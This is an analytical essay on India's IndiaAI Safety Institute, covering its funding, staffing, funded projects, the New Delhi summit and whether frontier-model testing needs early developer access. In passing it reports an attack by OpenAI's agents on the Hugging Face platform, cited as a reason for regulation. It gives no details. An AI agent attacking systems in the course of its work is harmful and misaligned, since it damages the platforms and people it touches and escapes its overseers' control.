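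An Indian institute would not need to match the British budget to do similar work. Office space and most salaries cost less in India, and the institute could use processors that the mission has already paid for. Experienced frontier researchers are the exception, because they can work almost anywhere and their pay depends on what American companies offer. India could easily afford the American centre's budget, but the centre's recent troubles count against using it as a model. OpenAI, whose products the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

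Lack of money may not be the immediate obstacle. Eda cites a parliamentary committee's finding that the IndiaAI Mission spent only 32 per cent of its allocation for 2025–26, and its budget for the following year fell by half. The unspent money could have funded a modest institute. That funding would be less secure than the British institute's, which has a planned budget up to March 2030, because money from the IndiaAI Mission ends with the mission unless the government renews it.

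### Staff

Britain designed its institute like a startup within government, with flexible hiring. Sahiba thinks this helps an institute keep up with a fast-moving field, and she wanted the Indian one to employ "cutting-edge researchers" who follow new harms as they appear. O'Brien had also asked the government how it would choose the institute's members, and it didn't answer that either.

Eda has thought more than most about staffing, although he proposes a general AI body, not a safety institute. He complains that generalist administrators run India's technology missions, and that the missions hire technical people on contract and lose their knowledge when the contracts end. His model is DARPA, the American defence research agency, which has about 220 people and lets programme managers with technical backgrounds decide what to fund. He proposes a body of 100 to 150 people in the complex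 that houses the Prime Minister's Office. Most senior staff would come from frontier AI companies, universities and similar organisations, in India and abroad, and serve fixed terms of several years.

Testing requires specialists even more than Eda's broader project does. Someone who has never tried to get round a model's safeguards will struggle to judge how good they are, and an official on a two-year rotation would leave soon after learning how. The technical advisory council that CeRAI suggests would bring in some expertise cheaply, but a council that meets only occasionally cannot run tests in the short period before a model's release.

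Fixed terms also have a drawback. Eda wants technical judgement to be permanent, but under his plan all the senior staff would eventually leave. He also admires South Korea's technology agencies, where specialists spend whole careers. An institute could combine both approaches by keeping a small permanent team and bringing in others for a few years. It could still use generalist officials, who know how to get a budget approved and persuade other ministries to act on a finding. Eda credits the existing system with UPI, India's successful payments network, but he objects to putting generalists in charge of technical decisions.

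Good technical staff also need stable leadership. The American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

### What Bhandari's access argument would require

If Bhandari is right that a safety institute could help India get early access to frontier models, his argument has several implications for the institute's design, though he has not proposed any of them himself.

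The institute's mandate would have to include frontier models and the dangers that lead developers to restrict them, especially cyberattacks. An institute that studied only bias and Indian languages could do useful work on models that anyone can buy, but it would have little reason to ask for early access to frontier models and little to offer developers in return. The Indian institute would not need regulatory powers.

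The institute's home would have to be secure enough for a developer to trust it with an unreleased model. This favours a strong hub with its own protected computers and a short list of authorised users. The universities in the network could test models after release, when secrecy matters less. The hub would also need the standing to deal with Washington. MeitY handled the talks over Mythos, and a university centre would struggle to conduct such talks alone.

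The institute would have to spend first on security and on salaries for people who can test frontier models. A team as small as the one Bhandari admires in the semiconductor programme could be enough. Developers would also want to know what happens when these people leave, since someone who has spent three years examining unreleased models could be valuable to a competitor. Fixed-term contracts would need strict rules on confidentiality and later employment.

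Finally, the institute would need agreements with developers covering which models it sees, how long before release, what it may publish and who else in government learns the results. India already has some relationships to build on. PTI's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026) reports that Anthropic works with CERT-In on cyber defence and with another government body on modernising public services, and plans to open its Indian laboratory in early 2027. But the institute would have to explain to Anthropic what it could add to CERT-In's work, since CERT-In already has Mythos.

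## Judging the IndiaAI Safety Institute by what it can do

On 30 January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and IT, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, along with more than 18,000 graphics processors and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the official article published the next day, the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute on a hub-and-spoke model. Universities, research bodies and companies would join the hub and take up projects under the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Their research would use Indian datasets and take account of the country's social and linguistic diversity.

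The institute was launched after March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. Some accounts give March 2024 as the institute's own launch date, including one from late 2025 by Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

### Partners and projects

On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI, the government division that runs the mission, invited universities, startups, companies and government agencies to apply to become partners of the institute. It later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells by expertise.

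The institute's mandate, also set out in the call, is to develop Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems, write frameworks and guidelines for Indian conditions, run training programmes, and strengthen India's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems". The cells would do most of the technical work, but the hub would still need people who could assign the tasks and judge the results, and the call does not describe any. Applicants with questions had to write to a ministry email address that seems to belong to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, a separate international body.

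It is unclear which organisations became partners. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported in March 2026 that the institute was "working to build AI safety, security, and trust", but described its partners only in general terms.

The government chose the first eight research projects from more than 2,000 proposals, according to Inshorts' *Govt selects 8 responsible AI projects under IndiaAI mission*. MeitY listed eight projects in its answer to Derek O'Brien in December 2024, so they are older than the institute and are little evidence of what it has achieved. A second call for projects covered watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. Ray counted thirteen projects in late 2025, and the mission's chief operating officer gave the same number in October 2026. New India Samachar reported eight in March 2026, but it was probably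 repeating older material.

Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation website, names seven of the thirteen in its mid-2026 summary of a government update. Three detect forged audio or video, including Saakshya, which is run by the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras. The other four deal with bias in medical AI, explainable AI for security, machine unlearning, and training a model on data from several owners without pooling it.

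The machine unlearning project, at IIT Jodhpur, is about removing the effects of incorrect, corrupted or harmful training data from a model. This is hard because each training example slightly changes a huge number of parameters, the internal values that together determine what the model does, so there is no separate record of the example to delete. The surest way to remove an example is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods are meant to change the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, without damaging its other abilities. Researchers can check the result on a small model by comparing it with one retrained without the data.

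A hospital could use such a method to remove a patient's records from a diagnostic model, and a developer could use it to remove instructions for making a weapon. But it requires access to the model's parameters, so Indian researchers could apply it to Indian models and open ones, but would need the developer's help to apply it to a closed American model. None of the seven projects tests whether a frontier model can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon.

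### The guidelines and the New Delhi summit

The institute gained a place in national policy in November 2025, when the government published AI governance guidelines drafted by a committee that Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, had chaired. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, listed the institute among the new institutions that the guidelines were establishing, alongside an AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The description was odd, because the minister had announced the institute a year earlier. MeitY did set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial group to coordinate AI policy, in 2026, as Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported.

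The institute was much less prominent in the preparations for the New Delhi summit. Ray found it "notably absent so far from the agenda", although she expected some demonstrations from the funded projects. The summit dealt with safety mainly through one of its seven working groups, Safe and Trusted AI, which Ravindran chaired with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. The final declaration, which did not include the word "safety", had the support of 92 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

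Singh and colleagues report that thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, also signed voluntary commitments to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The promise on languages is close to the institute's mandate, but the companies are responsible for acting on it. According to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, critics thought the commitments too weak on child safety and national security. Ravindran considers them a reasonable achievement, though he acknowledges that organisers kept them "lightweight" and that two companies refused to sign.

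Ravindran's working group produced a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed, and proposed an AI Safety Commons, the shared repository of tests for developing countries. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, he calls it the Trusted AI Commons. By June 2026 the organisers had begun gathering material for it, and Ravindran expected India to be the host. Governments had not committed enough money for the Commons to develop anything itself, so it would start by collecting other people's work. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would be an obvious choice to run it, but Ravindran does not mention the institute in the interview.

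### Signs of a working institute

Officials have described differently whether the institute exists yet. In a 2025 written reply quoted in The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*, the government stated that India "has established" it, and the call for partners used almost the same words. But in October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, told a conference in New Delhi that the mission intended to add projects after the institute's formal constitution, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The newspaper was paraphrasing him, and the sentence could refer to a step already taken, but it more naturally suggests that the government had still not formally constituted the institute twenty months after announcing it. Six days before the conference, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times had urged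 India to get its own AI safety institute.

The institute does not appear to have announced a director. Asianet Newsable reported that the mission got new leaders in June 2026, with Saurabh Vijay as chief executive and Shrivastava as chief operating officer. Shrivastava now speaks publicly about the institute, but he also helps run a programme that buys processors and funds Indian models. The institute does not appear to employ its own testers either. Official descriptions refer to partners and cells, and the researchers who run the funded projects work for their universities.

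Neither the January announcement nor the web page for the call mentions a separate budget. The call refers to the terms of a grant-in-aid, which suggests that partners would receive grants from the mission. Those grants could pay for useful research, but a grant to a university does not give the hub money to hire staff or build a secure testing laboratory.

The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of any frontier model. At the same conference as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". Developing Indian benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models, is part of the first item in the institute's mandate. A small Indian test set may well exist, but Vatsa's complaint carries some weight because he works at one of the universities that the mission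 funds for this kind of research.

Official accounts of the institute do not describe any testing agreements with developers. CERT-In, rather than the institute, received Mythos. Ravindran reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea of the Commons, but supporting a public repository is much easier for a company than handing over an unreleased model.

The same accounts do not mention membership of the international network of safety institutes. India had not endorsed the Seoul Declaration's call for such a network, though this alone would not prevent it from joining later. India has instead encouraged a Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, which brings together research institutes and civil society groups. The network launched at the New Delhi summit with the mission's approval but has no government backing. It could therefore help Indian researchers share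 methods without giving the institute a place among its foreign counterparts.

### The case for a local institute

The government designed the institute mainly to protect Indians from harm and to produce tools that suit the country, so it would be unfair to judge it only by whether it tests frontier models. A detector that recognises a cloned voice in a scam call is useful even if the institute has no ties to frontier developers such as Anthropic. Judged by these aims, the funded projects are a reasonable start, although the mission could have funded them without creating an institute. The mandate also includes next-generation AI systems, so frontier testing is at least partly within it.

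Ravindran also rejects the criticism that the summit sidelined safety. He estimates that more than 60 per cent of its events and discussions dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is too broad to show how much time participants spent on frontier risks. His better argument is that in countries where AI could improve basic healthcare and education, it would be wrong to open the discussion with a minute probability of human extinction. He would rather encourage people to use AI and work out the necessary safeguards as they do.

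That is a good reason not to make extinction the main subject of a summit in New Delhi, but a weaker reason to postpone work on frontier models, because some of their dangers are now ordinary, such as break-ins at banks. Ravindran largely accepts this. He calls automated discovery of software flaws alarming if India is complacent, and wants the country to use existing models quickly to repair its own software. He also concedes that India has to rely on "someone else's frontier model" for this, because Indian developers had concentrated on other applications. He thinks India should try to join the two countries that lead in AI, and that governments will have to negotiate access with each other. He disputes that India abandoned safety, but does not claim that it was ready for Mythos.

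The government's position seems to have shifted during the autumn of 2026. Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) reported that in September IT ministry sources were still contrasting India's focus on applications with other countries' worries about frontier models, though they acknowledged the safety risks and were tightening the rules on reporting incidents. In October Shrivastava cited Mythos, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, as reasons why proper regulation and guardrails were badly needed. The next day Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, adding that industry would have to do most of the regulating. The paper was delayed, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed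 this to advances in the models. If the ministry has to rethink its plans whenever a stronger model appears, it would benefit from an institute that can tell it what those models can do.

### What Bhandari may have meant

When Bhandari wrote in July 2026 that India "has not yet built" safety institutes and testing frameworks, the IndiaAI Safety Institute had existed for eighteen months, at least on paper. He must have known that one was likely, since he and Chaudhuri had predicted it in a 2024 paper. There are two plausible explanations for why he does not name it.

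He may have discounted it because he thought an announcement and a set of research grants do not amount to an institute. This would fit the preference for building things over publishing plans that Bhandari shows when he compares the chip and AI missions. He also makes his claim without qualification, rather than writing that India has built too little or built it badly.

Or he may have meant that the institute exists but is immature. He was describing an "institutional and technical ecosystem", which could be missing even if one of its parts had been started. He also writes that India "has begun to engage" with the things it knows it lacks, including the infrastructure to evaluate frontier AI, which suggests that he sees an unfinished effort.

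Bhandari's silence is weak evidence for either explanation. When he asks how the IndiaAI Mission has performed, he mentions its official goals for computing, data and Indian AI capabilities but not ethical AI, so he may not have been thinking about the institute. His sentence was also literally correct if Shrivastava's October remark meant, as it appears to, that the government had not yet formally constituted the institute.
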